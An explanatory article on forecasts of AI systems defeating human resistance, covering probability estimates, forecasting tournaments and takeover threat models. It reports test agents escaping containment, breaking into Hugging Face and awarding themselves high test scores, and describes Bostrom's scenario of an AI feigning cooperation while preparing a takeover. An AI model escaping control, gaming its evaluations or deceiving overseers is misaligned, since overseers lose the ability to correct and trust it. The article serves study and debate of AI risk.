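# Forecasts that advanced AI will prevail over people who resist it

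## What does it mean to forecast that AI will prevail over people who resist?

A forecast that AI will prevail over people who resist it is a prediction that AI systems, usually more capable than today's, will win a contest against resisting stakeholders. These are people or institutions that an AI system affects and that try to stop, limit or undo its deployment or its actions. They can be individuals, such as an engineer who cuts the power to a server, or institutions, such as a union, a regulator or an army. Deployment means putting an AI system to use outside the setting in which its developers built it.

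The worry is about as old as the computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. It has become more serious with the arrival of AI agents, systems that use software tools and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The people who now make forecasts about it include AI researchers, philosophers and superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts). Many of them have in mind a superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

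One prominent forecaster is Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a lecture series from November 2026, Christiano (2026) describes a world in which AI systems are in charge, as humans are now. In that world, a president who tried to stop them would have as little effect as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A conflict between sides of such unequal material strength is called an asymmetric conflict.

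### Three claims that sound alike

The sentence "people won't be able to stop it" can mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The open conflict forecast is that AI systems will act against the people who oppose them and defeat them. In Christiano's version, described in El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), AI systems take control of a single company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies, recruit human allies and keep gaining power until they displace humanity. Nothing like that has happened. The nearest real case dates from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing in a closed environment got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control*, the breach lasted from July 11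 to 13, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19. El Diario de Sonora reported that the agents had also taken over parts of OpenAI's internal systems and begun to award themselves high test scores. So AI systems did overcome human defenders for some days, in a limited area, before people stopped them.

Lost leverage is the claim that human opposition will stop mattering because AI has replaced the people whose cooperation used to matter. A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers' work, but does little harm if software can do that work instead. This can happen without any AI system attacking anyone, and researchers call the large-scale version gradual disempowerment. Freelance writing offers a small example. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of one online labour platform on which writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% in the four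 months after ChatGPT's release. Other research they cite found a sharp drop in demand for writing and translation, alongside a 24% rise in demand for machine learning programmers. A translator who turns down a poor rate in that market has less bargaining power than before. This evidence is far from showing that whole populations would lose political influence, and national studies in Denmark and the United States have found no effect on overall employment.

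Imposed deployment is the claim that companies or states will put AI systems to use over the objections of workers, communities or regulators, so the winners are human. The objectors can include people who build the technology. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports that employees of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic worry that their most advanced unreleased models may become too capable to release safely, and that some researchers question whether to train stronger ones at all until safety methods improve. That dispute is unresolved, so it illustrates this kind of contest but doesn't show who wins. Bengio and colleagues name economic incentives, strategic rivalry and the expectation that early adopters gain a lasting advantage as pressures on companies, none of which requires an AI system with goals of its own.

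The three claims need different evidence. A city installing software despite a union's protest is evidence about unions and cities, but not about whether an AI system could defeat an army. Still, one claim coming true can make another more likely. A company that overrides objectors and connects an AI system to a power grid or a payment network gives the system access it would otherwise have had to win.

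### Power over people and power to do things

"Prevail" can also mean either takeover or disempowerment. In an AI takeover, in the usual sense, AI systems gain power over humanity that humanity has not granted and cannot take back. Disempowerment means that humans lose the ability to shape their own future, whether or not anyone dies. A takeover would not obviously lead to disempowerment. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, a philosophy paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Bales (2024) asks what would have to be true for it to do so.

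Bales starts from two meanings of power. Power-over is the ability to make others do what they would not otherwise do. A basketball coach has legitimate power-over a team because the players consent and benefit. He calls illegitimate power-over "domination". Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. If a researcher cures cancer and grows rich, her power-to increases, and so does that of the patients who recover. Unlike domination, which always has a victim, power-to can increase without harming anyone.

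The standard argument for expecting AI systems to seek power concerns power-to. Money, energy and computing hardware help with nearly any goal, so a system that selects its actions to advance a goal will tend to acquire them. Philosophers call this the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis does not by itself imply that humans will lose. One party's gain is another's loss when "power" means power over others, but not necessarily when it means power-to. A forecaster therefore also has to show either that AI systems would come to dominate people, or that in gathering resources for themselves they would take what people need.

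Much then depends on the systems' goals. Bales contrasts a stock-trading system that aims to make money without limit, at any time and by any means, with one that aims to advise on a single trade within the next minute. A goal like the first gives a system reason to treat even slight human interference as a threat, and to keep acquiring resources until little remains for anyone else. Bales considers it an open empirical question whether future systems will have such goals.

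He also distinguishes between the losses that people might suffer. Under domination, AI systems direct human behaviour illegitimately. Incapacitation means that people can no longer secure food, shelter, friendship and the other things that make a good life. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole no longer influences the course of civilisation. These losses can occur separately. In one of his scenarios, nobody dies and humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and lives well on them, but it is disenfranchised on an enormous scale because AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy in which humans have no say.

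A takeover need not kill anyone. Bales sets extinction aside as a separate question, but notes that disenfranchisement would remove one safeguard against it, since many decisions are now made by people who care whether humanity continues. Christiano considers it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or shortly after, but he counts even a bloodless takeover as the end of human self-determination. Comparing two forecasts therefore requires checking whether both are about control or one is about deaths.

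### The chain behind the forecast

Behind any forecast of open conflict stands a chain of events. Sufficiently capable AI systems come to exist. They act against human wishes. People notice and resist. The resistance fails. The loss is permanent. Each event has a probability given that the earlier ones have occurred, and the probability of the whole chain is the product:

P(permanent defeat) = P(capable systems) × P(they act against us) × P(people notice and resist) × P(resistance fails) × P(no recovery)

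The statement "AI would win" is only about whether resistance would fail. Forecasters call the probability of this "success given an attempt", meaning how likely AI systems would be to prevail if they did act against human opposition. A person can rate it very high and still find the whole chain of events unlikely. For example, someone might assign 50% to capable systems being built, 20% to those systems acting against human wishes, 80% to humans noticing and resisting, 90% to that resistance failing, and 70% to the outcome being permanent. These invented figures multiply to about 5%. This person thinks humans would very likely lose a fight with AI, but that the fight will probably never happen.

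Bales accepts that the case for human disempowerment would be relatively strong if AI systems became radically more capable than humans and pursued unbounded goals. But he guesses that they won't seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act in time to reduce the risk. Christiano is much more worried, but he also gives separate estimates for a system that could take over and for an actual takeover. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview (Patel, 2026), he puts the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three if nobody slows development. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives his estimate for an actual takeover. The two estimates rest on different conditions, so dividing one by the other wouldn't be useful.

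If people fail to notice a takeover attempt, the chain breaks, but they are no safer, because AI can still take over without meeting resistance. With the invented figures above, 2% of the probability lies in attempts that nobody notices or resists. If all of those succeeded permanently, the total would rise from about 5% to about 7%. Christiano takes this possibility seriously. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes his doubt that risk assessment and governance are mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. A forecaster may therefore give open struggle a low probability either because they trust human defences or because they have very little confidence in them.

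Splitting the forecast up also makes it easier to test. Christiano concedes that AI takeover has no reference class, meaning a set of comparable past cases that could be used to estimate how often it happens. But there are candidate reference classes for the failure of resistance, since weaker parties have fought stronger ones throughout recorded history.

### What "easily" adds

Many forecasters make the stronger claim that AI systems would win easily. This implies that the victory would be quick, involve few losses for the AI systems, and leave people little chance of recovery. These need not go together, since an AI system might prevail after decades of destructive struggle, or win quickly and then lose everything when its electricity supply failed.

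People need time to notice, agree and act. In July 2026, OpenAI detected the suspicious activity on its systems six days after the breach of Hugging Face had ended. That delay was survivable partly because of the agents' goals. According to the summary published with Christiano's lectures, he believes the episode followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, but that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles or aim for full control.

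The expected losses from a conflict also affect whether an AI system would start one. Bales compares AI systems to nations, which sometimes take what they want by war but often trade for it, because war is expensive even for the victor and the aggressor may lose. If an AI system used force, humans would try to shut it down with the help of any AI systems they still controlled, and if several powerful systems were competing, humans might ally with some against others. These risks could give a system good reason to bargain, unless it had a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in capability large enough to let one actor dominate all others. Anyone who concludes that an AI system would win easily should therefore also think it more likely that a system with hostile goals would try.

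This reasoning partly reverses for the most powerful systems. Bales points out that an AI system would have little reason to control people if it were so strong that their labour was of no use to it and their anger could not threaten it. Domination makes most sense in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, where a system can overpower humans but still has some use for them or could still be threatened by them. People would not necessarily be safe from a system beyond that zone, because if its goals were unlimited it could take the resources they live on without ruling them.

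A disaster differs from a takeover in that people can recover from it. The subtitle of Patel's interview with Christiano quotes his remark that "it would be hard for humanity to recover", which is a much weaker claim than that recovery would be impossible.

### How the International AI Safety Report treats loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define "loss of control" as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their own control weakens. The active kind corresponds roughly to open conflict, and the passive kind overlaps with lost leverage. Their chapter on the subject deals with the active kind.

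Experts disagree widely about the risk. Some consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others reply that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour and prevent it. These replies reject different steps in the argument, so two people who both call the risk negligible may agree on little else. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dispute to different views on how capable future systems will be, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Each of these questions is a crux, meaning that its answer would change how much two people disagree.

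Researchers argue that loss of control requires an AI system with the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The propensity can come from a human who instructs the system to escape control. Researchers more often worry that the system will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend.

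Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems showed early signs of the capabilities that loss of control would require, but not at levels that would enable it. They drew on evidence published before December 2025, and the attack on Hugging Face came seven months later. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of 40 experts, judged that the attack combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, all outside the laboratory. Even so, the panel's brief, described in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), does not predict a severe loss of control. Zaobao's *AI会否失控毁灭人类？* argues that one intrusion by models under test is a long way from a system that can hold resources for years and keep humans from intervening.

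Some of the disagreement about that incident is over what "loss of control" means. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told an audience in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, according to Hindustan Times. He would be wrong under the definition in the International AI Safety Report, because people halted the agents and took their systems back. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses a broader definition, a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, and several days in July 2026 arguably meet it. A forecast of "loss of control by 2028" could thus refer to a catastrophe or to something that has already happened.

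## How do forecasters put a number on it?

Forecasters have no comparable past events from which to calculate the probability of an AI takeover, so every published estimate is a judgement. They try to make that judgement more reliable by splitting the event into steps and multiplying the probabilities, by polling large numbers of people, or by having people who disagree debate and then forecast again. Their estimates range from a small fraction of 1% to well over 50%.

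### Multiplying the steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that power-seeking AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. By that he means, roughly, an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures still open to human civilisation. Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assigned a probability to each of six premises, assuming each time that the earlier ones are true:

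1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (science, military strategy, persuasion), that make plans, and that understand how power would help those plans: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build such systems: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
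4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

Human resistance matters most at the fifth step, when AI systems have already done about as much damage as six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith thinks people could still correct the problem. Governments might ban certain systems, companies might recall products, and countries that normally distrust each other might sign agreements. He notes that a few nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States. But correction might also fail. Capabilities might rise too fast for anyone to learn from accidents, cautious developers might fall behind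 reckless ones because safety measures reduce performance, or misaligned systems might behave well for years after deployment while waiting for a better moment. He puts the probability that correction fails at 40%, partly because a world that has reached this step is already in serious trouble.

If the other five figures stay the same, the total rises to about 12% when the fifth step has a probability of 95% and falls to about 0.6% when it has a probability of 5%. Two people who disagree only about whether resistance would fail could therefore reach totals that differ by a factor of 19. Carlsmith's first four steps multiply to 13.5%, so even a person who was certain that humans would lose could not reach a total above about 13% without changing another figure.

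Carlsmith's 40% is his probability that AI systems prevail once they have already done a trillion dollars of damage. Step four excludes attempts that people stop earlier, and his doubts at that step rest partly on "warning shots", smaller failures that alert people in time. His probability of an AI victory would presumably be lower if it were measured from the first attempt.

Carlsmith asks readers not to put much weight on any of these numbers. When he used low and high values for the premises, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also worries that most people he discusses the subject with share his concern. In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

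### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks Carlsmith's method produces low numbers almost regardless of the facts. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that a person who wants to look reasonably uncertain will put about 50% on every step. Multiplying the estimates for *n* steps then gives an answer near 1 in 2^*n*, a pattern Soares calls the multi-stage fallacy. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two.

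The arithmetic is sound, but Soares argues that people estimate the later steps badly because they don't fully imagine a world where the earlier ones have happened. If companies have built power-seeking systems, deployed them and let them do a trillion dollars of damage, then whatever allowed that, such as very fast progress or incompetent institutions, probably also makes the next failure more likely. The later probabilities should therefore be much closer to 100% than a cautious forecaster would like to write down.

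Soares also objects that Carlsmith's version requires six things to happen for catastrophe, while survival needs only one of them not to. He shows that survival can also be made to depend on several conditions. Suppose it requires at least twenty years of preparation, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously. Illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put humanity's chances at 22.5%. Soares's own guesses for Carlsmith's six steps multiply to about 69% for catastrophe, and he considers even that too low.

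Carlsmith replied that some predictions really are chains of steps, so multiplying the probabilities is appropriate. His example is a prediction that lightning will hit you next New Year's Day while a shark is eating you, shortly after you have won the lottery. On this view, forecasters need to choose steps that match the real structure of the event. He had also tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. That isn't a very strong check, since he already knew his six-step answer and says he had got used to thinking in those terms.

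Eli Lifland, a forecaster, made a related objection in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that humanity will be safe only if it reaches a state in which no developer anywhere will deploy a system that disempowers people. Carlsmith's steps encourage readers to ask whether one system, or one group of systems, would succeed, which makes it easy to forget how many developers would all have to behave well, possibly for decades. Carlsmith agreed that this state matters, but thought that a forecast of good outcomes in general would have to cover too much else, including human misuse of AI and risks unrelated to AI.

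Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, asked some of them to estimate a probability for each of the same six steps. Carlsmith (2023) published their May 2023 answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capable systems possible | 65% | 80% | 65% | 85% |
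| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% | 75% | 90% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity disempowered | 40% | 5% | 80% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% | 100% |
| Product | 5% | 0.2% | 30% | 69% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps. They thought dangerous systems were more likely to be possible, more tempting to build and harder to align. Their total is low only because of their estimates for the later steps. The widest gap is at the fifth step, where their figure is an eighth of his. If they had used his 40% for that step, the product of their estimates would have been 1.7%.

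These answers also provide a rough test of Soares's objection. The superforecasters' median probabilities for the individual steps multiply to 0.2%, but when asked for the overall probability they gave 1%, five times as high. Soares would predict a difference in this direction, but it is weak evidence because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' individual products.

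The superforecasters' answers to related questions were hard to reconcile. They put the chance of AGI, or AI with roughly human-level general ability, by 2070 at 40%, but the chance of the planning systems in Carlsmith's first step by the same date at 80%. Carlsmith accepts that the two figures are technically compatible because the definitions differ, but he isn't sure the difference justifies so large a gap. If AGI is developed by 2070, the superforecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 at 6%.

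Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only a little. The superforecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he didn't know how much a good record on short-range questions should count for a forecast spanning half a century. He regards the sixth step as largely a question of ethics, where forecasting skill helps little. But he concedes that he would have become more worried if their estimates had been higher than his, so to be consistent he had to become somewhat less worried when they were lower.

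### What a survey question can do to the answer

Surveys cover far more people than these exercises, but respondents seldom have to explain or defend their numbers. In the best-known example, from 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them how likely "human inability to control" advanced AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%. It asked others a broader question, how likely future AI advances were to cause the same outcome in any way, and their median answer was 5%.

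Those two results can't both describe what AI researchers believe. Loss of control is only one of the ways in which AI advances might ruin humanity, so it can't be twice as likely as all of them together. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to picture, or respondents who thought the risk was small but real may have picked a round number. Either way, a difference of a few percentage points between two surveys may come from the wording alone.

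The estimate also depends on which outcome experts are asked about. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, asked AI experts how likely two outcomes were by 2100. They gave a 12% chance to a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and 3% to extinction. A report that experts fear an AI catastrophe and a report that they think extinction is unlikely may therefore be based on the same people's answers.

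Neither outcome would include a bloodless takeover, but Carlsmith's fifth step would, because it requires only that people lose power permanently. So would the "disempowerment" in the AI Impacts question. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of a later project complained that the project focused on extinction, which he thought perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. He largely agreed with the worried experts about those broader outcomes, but a question about extinction alone would have made him seem much less worried than he was.

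### Putting opponents in the same room

The 2022 questions came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October. Experts and superforecasters worked together and had an incentive to share persuasive arguments, but their forecasts hardly converged over those months. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and of extinction at 0.38%. The AI experts' estimate for extinction was about eight times as high.

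In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander found the results awkward because he had earlier put the risk of extinction from AI alone at 33%. He suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little. A participant who commented on Carlsmith's account of the superforecasters similarly complained that there was barely any arguing in his subgroup.

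The institute tried again with a smaller and more intensive project. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents have to state each other's views fairly and then look for evidence that would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 and brought together eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" participants, a mix of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field. Participants read background material, debated online and met in pairs on video calls, most of which had a moderator. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

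Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how policymakers and the public had begun responding to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

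These medians don't show what experts or superforecasters think in general, because Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. The project can show why well-informed people keep disagreeing. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason, because by the end each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other group used.

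### Where the two groups parted

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups disagreed mainly on how long AI will take to far exceed humans in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing every human will remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how adequately society will respond to the danger.

Timing accounts for more of the disagreement than is apparent from the headline figures. Both groups were close to 90% confident that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the median date they gave for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Some skeptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that many less common tasks would still require people.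 Over the next thousand years, the groups gave similar probabilities, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics, to a broader set of severe outcomes that included a halving of the population or very low human well-being.

The two groups disagreed about goals partly because they trusted different evidence. The concerned group thought AI systems would probably seek resources whatever their goals, an idea called instrumental convergence. Skeptics saw no convincing argument that such a system would decide to eliminate humanity, and some thought a benevolent system was just as likely. The skeptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the world before giving much weight to a theory of it.

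The skeptics argued that killing everyone would stay hard because there are so many people, some in remote places, living under very different conditions. A disaster that killed billions could still leave a viable population. To kill everyone, they thought, an AI system would have to deliberately hunt down the survivors or be so indifferent to them that it destroyed nearly everything for raw materials. One skeptic, under the alias Flint, thought humans were too resilient and widely spread for anything less to kill them all.

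The concerned group accepted that extinction is difficult by present means, but argued that these are a poor guide to what a far more capable opponent could do. They started from the record of other species, many of which died out after humans arrived, including large mammals on most continents. Soares, commenting on Carlsmith and not on this project, gives the most extreme version of the argument. He imagines an AI system designing microscopic machines that spread unnoticed into every human bloodstream and then kill everyone at once, so that living somewhere remote would be no protection. Nobody has built the technology this scenario depends on. Carlsmith told him that it becomes harder to tell such stories without nanotechnology, engineered diseases or nearly unlimited hacking.

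The possibility that people in remote places would survive explains only part of the gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median estimate was 1% among skeptics and 32% in the concerned group. The skeptics' 1% was about ten times their estimate for existential catastrophe. They thought extinction was much harder to bring about than mass death, but they also thought mass death was unlikely.

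Skeptics believed that developers would test and restrict systems before they became superintelligent, and thought the concerned participants underrated safeguards that are very good but imperfect. They expected many steps between today's AI and extinction, with a chance to intervene at each one. The concerned participants argued that if AI promises great wealth or military advantage, no company or country will want to stop first, and countries will find it harder to agree just when they need to. One of them, under the alias Teshi, called the leading laboratories reckless and said they were neglecting even straightforward precautions.

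Carlsmith and Soares had much the same argument about warning shots. Soares used the example of the coronavirus pandemic, a $10 trillion warning about biological risk. He predicted that governments still wouldn't ban the riskiest experiments on viruses, and asked why they would do better against AI, which has enormous business interests behind it. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but replied that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were smaller disasters and changed policy a great deal. If an AI system killed 50 million people before humans regained control, he would expect research bans and even threats to bomb large computing centres. Soares agreed that a disaster like that might be enough, but didn't expect one, because he thinks only a very narrow range of ability would let a system do that much damage and still lose.

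### A question that might settle it

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to find cruxes that would be settled by 2030. In an invented example of an ideal crux, Alice puts the chance of AI-caused extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think the chance would be 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and below 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, which Alice gives a 1% chance and Bob 44%. They start 39 points apart, but once 2030 has come they will be less than one point apart, whether or not the growth happens.

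The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas and found nothing of the kind. The best question for narrowing the gap concerned an evaluation group then called ARC Evals and now called METR, which tests whether advanced AI systems have dangerous abilities. It asked whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar project would conclude that the most advanced models could do all of the following:

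- devise effective strategies for copying themselves without human help;
- acquire resources effectively;
- evade deactivation when operating "in the wild", outside a controlled test.

The median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that an evaluator would find all three abilities together, and the median skeptic gave 1%. Such a finding would raise the median skeptic's estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If no evaluator found them, the concerned group would be somewhat reassured, because AI would have advanced for years without these abilities appearing. Experiments have since produced evidence on replication and on resistance to shutdown, but the forecast event occurs only if an evaluator finds all three abilities together.

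Resolving even this crux would narrow the disagreement only slightly. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair of one skeptic and one concerned participant, it would reduce the expected gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5%. The gap between the group medians would also shrink only slightly. It starts at 24.9 points, with the concerned group at 25% and the skeptics at 0.1%. If the answer were yes, the medians would be 25% and 1%, a gap of 24 points. If it were no, they would be about 22.8% and 0.1%, a gap of nearly 23. These medians can come from different people, so they are only a rough guide to how far any two participants would converge.

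Part of the reason for such small movements is mathematical. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. People who are nearly certain must therefore expect to stay nearly certain. Someone at 0.1%, for example, can't expect more than a 10% chance of moving to 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of holding an estimate of 1% already adds 0.1% to the average.

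Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. Average US economic growth of 4% a year until 2030 wouldn't change either group's median estimate, and neither would a legal requirement to test AI systems before deployment. A theoretical solution to the alignment problem would lower the concerned group's median to 2% but leave the skeptics' unchanged. Two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people would raise the skeptics' median to 1.3%, though they gave this only about a 0.2% chance of happening.

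Each group's most informative question was about the views of its own side. For the skeptics, it was whether the typical superforecaster would have raised the probability of AI-caused extinction to at least 5% by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether three of five named alignment researchers would have halved their estimates. Paul Christiano is one of the five, and his warnings in November 2026 give little sign that he has halved his. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation for the pattern is that people expect trusted colleagues to change their minds only when important new information has appeared. It may also mean that some of these forecasts depend on whom the forecaster associates with.

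### How the forecasters have done so far

Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions remain open until 2030, but one from the 2022 tournament has been answered. Forecasters in that tournament predicted when AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters predicted 2035 and the experts predicted 2030. In July 2025, a Google DeepMind system reached a gold-medal score, which the olympiad's coordinators confirmed. The experts' prediction was about five years too late, and the superforecasters' about ten.

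The miss doesn't show that the more worried group is right about catastrophe. Both groups erred in the same direction, and they disagreed about extinction even though they had agreed about many short-term developments. The answers to Carlsmith's six steps show that superforecasters can expect dangerous systems to arrive and still trust people to contain them. But the miss weakens the superforecasters' case in one respect, because if abilities arrive a decade early, laws, defences and safety research have a decade less to develop.

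No one knows how well a good forecasting record predicts accuracy on questions about 2100. In one large competition that helped establish superforecasters' reputation, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research in which experts forecasting 25 years ahead beat simple extrapolation on at least some kinds of question, but did much worse than when forecasting two years ahead or less. Forecasts for 2100 extend about three times as far as the 25-year ones.

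The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's ninth survey, which closed on June 10, 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The survey asked about AI directly causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the same scale of catastrophe as in the 2022 tournament. Respondents answered separately for two scenarios. In the first, AI progresses slowly until 2030 and remains a capable assistant. In the second, it progresses so rapidly that it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

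| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid-progress scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow-progress scenario. These figures are not directly comparable with the 12% from the 2022 tournament, which came from different experts and was not conditional on a particular pace of progress.

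The panel gave far higher probabilities for smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. So superforecasters don't think AI is harmless, even though their estimates of extinction are low. The causes forecasters mentioned most often were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. Both could happen without an AI system that has hostile goals, so these percentages aren't forecasts of open conflict.

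Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They also gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. They disagreed over how severe a disaster would become. Some expected early accidents to force protective measures before a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity.

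## Why do some expect AI systems to win easily?

Soares and the superforecasters disagreed most about Carlsmith's fifth step, whether power-seeking AI that had already done great damage would go on to disempower humanity. Soares is confident that it would, because he thinks an opponent far more intelligent than people would beat them even if everyone on Earth fought on the same side. Others add that AI systems no smarter than people could win by outnumbering them.

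### What extra intelligence would be good for

In *Superintelligence*, first published in 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016) points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves, because the human brain has some capabilities that other brains lack. If machines came to surpass people in general intelligence, he argues, people could end up in the gorillas' position.

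Bostrom divides this general advantage into what he calls cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to his chapter on the subject, sets out what an AI system could do with them:

- intelligence amplification, to make itself more intelligent;
- strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition;
- social manipulation, to escape human control and win human support;
- hacking, to steal money, hardware and infrastructure;
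- technology research, to create military power;
- economic productivity, to generate wealth.

An AI system wouldn't need all of these skills at the start. One that was very good at AI research might build its own social skills. A participant in the guide's discussion pointed out that a system that was only persuasive might talk human researchers into improving it. Blocking one route therefore leaves others open. In Bostrom's takeover story, the system improves itself, prepares in secret while appearing cooperative, and acts openly only once it is too strong for people to stop.

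The same participants questioned his starting point. Humans may owe their dominance less to individual intelligence than to their ability to store and pass on what others have learned. If so, a single highly intelligent machine would have less of an advantage than the gorilla comparison suggests. The objection is weaker for a large group of AI systems, because they could copy everything one of them learned to all the others.

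Bostrom also asked whether the first project to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes how people who expect this think it would happen. Once AI systems could do most AI research, the number of human experts would no longer limit progress. Better systems would build still better ones, and rivals would be unable to close even a small lead. The leader would then develop weapons that nobody could counter, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, or missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence. Many of the people quoted in the paper are thinking of a state that controls its AI, but a misaligned AI system would hold the advantage itself.

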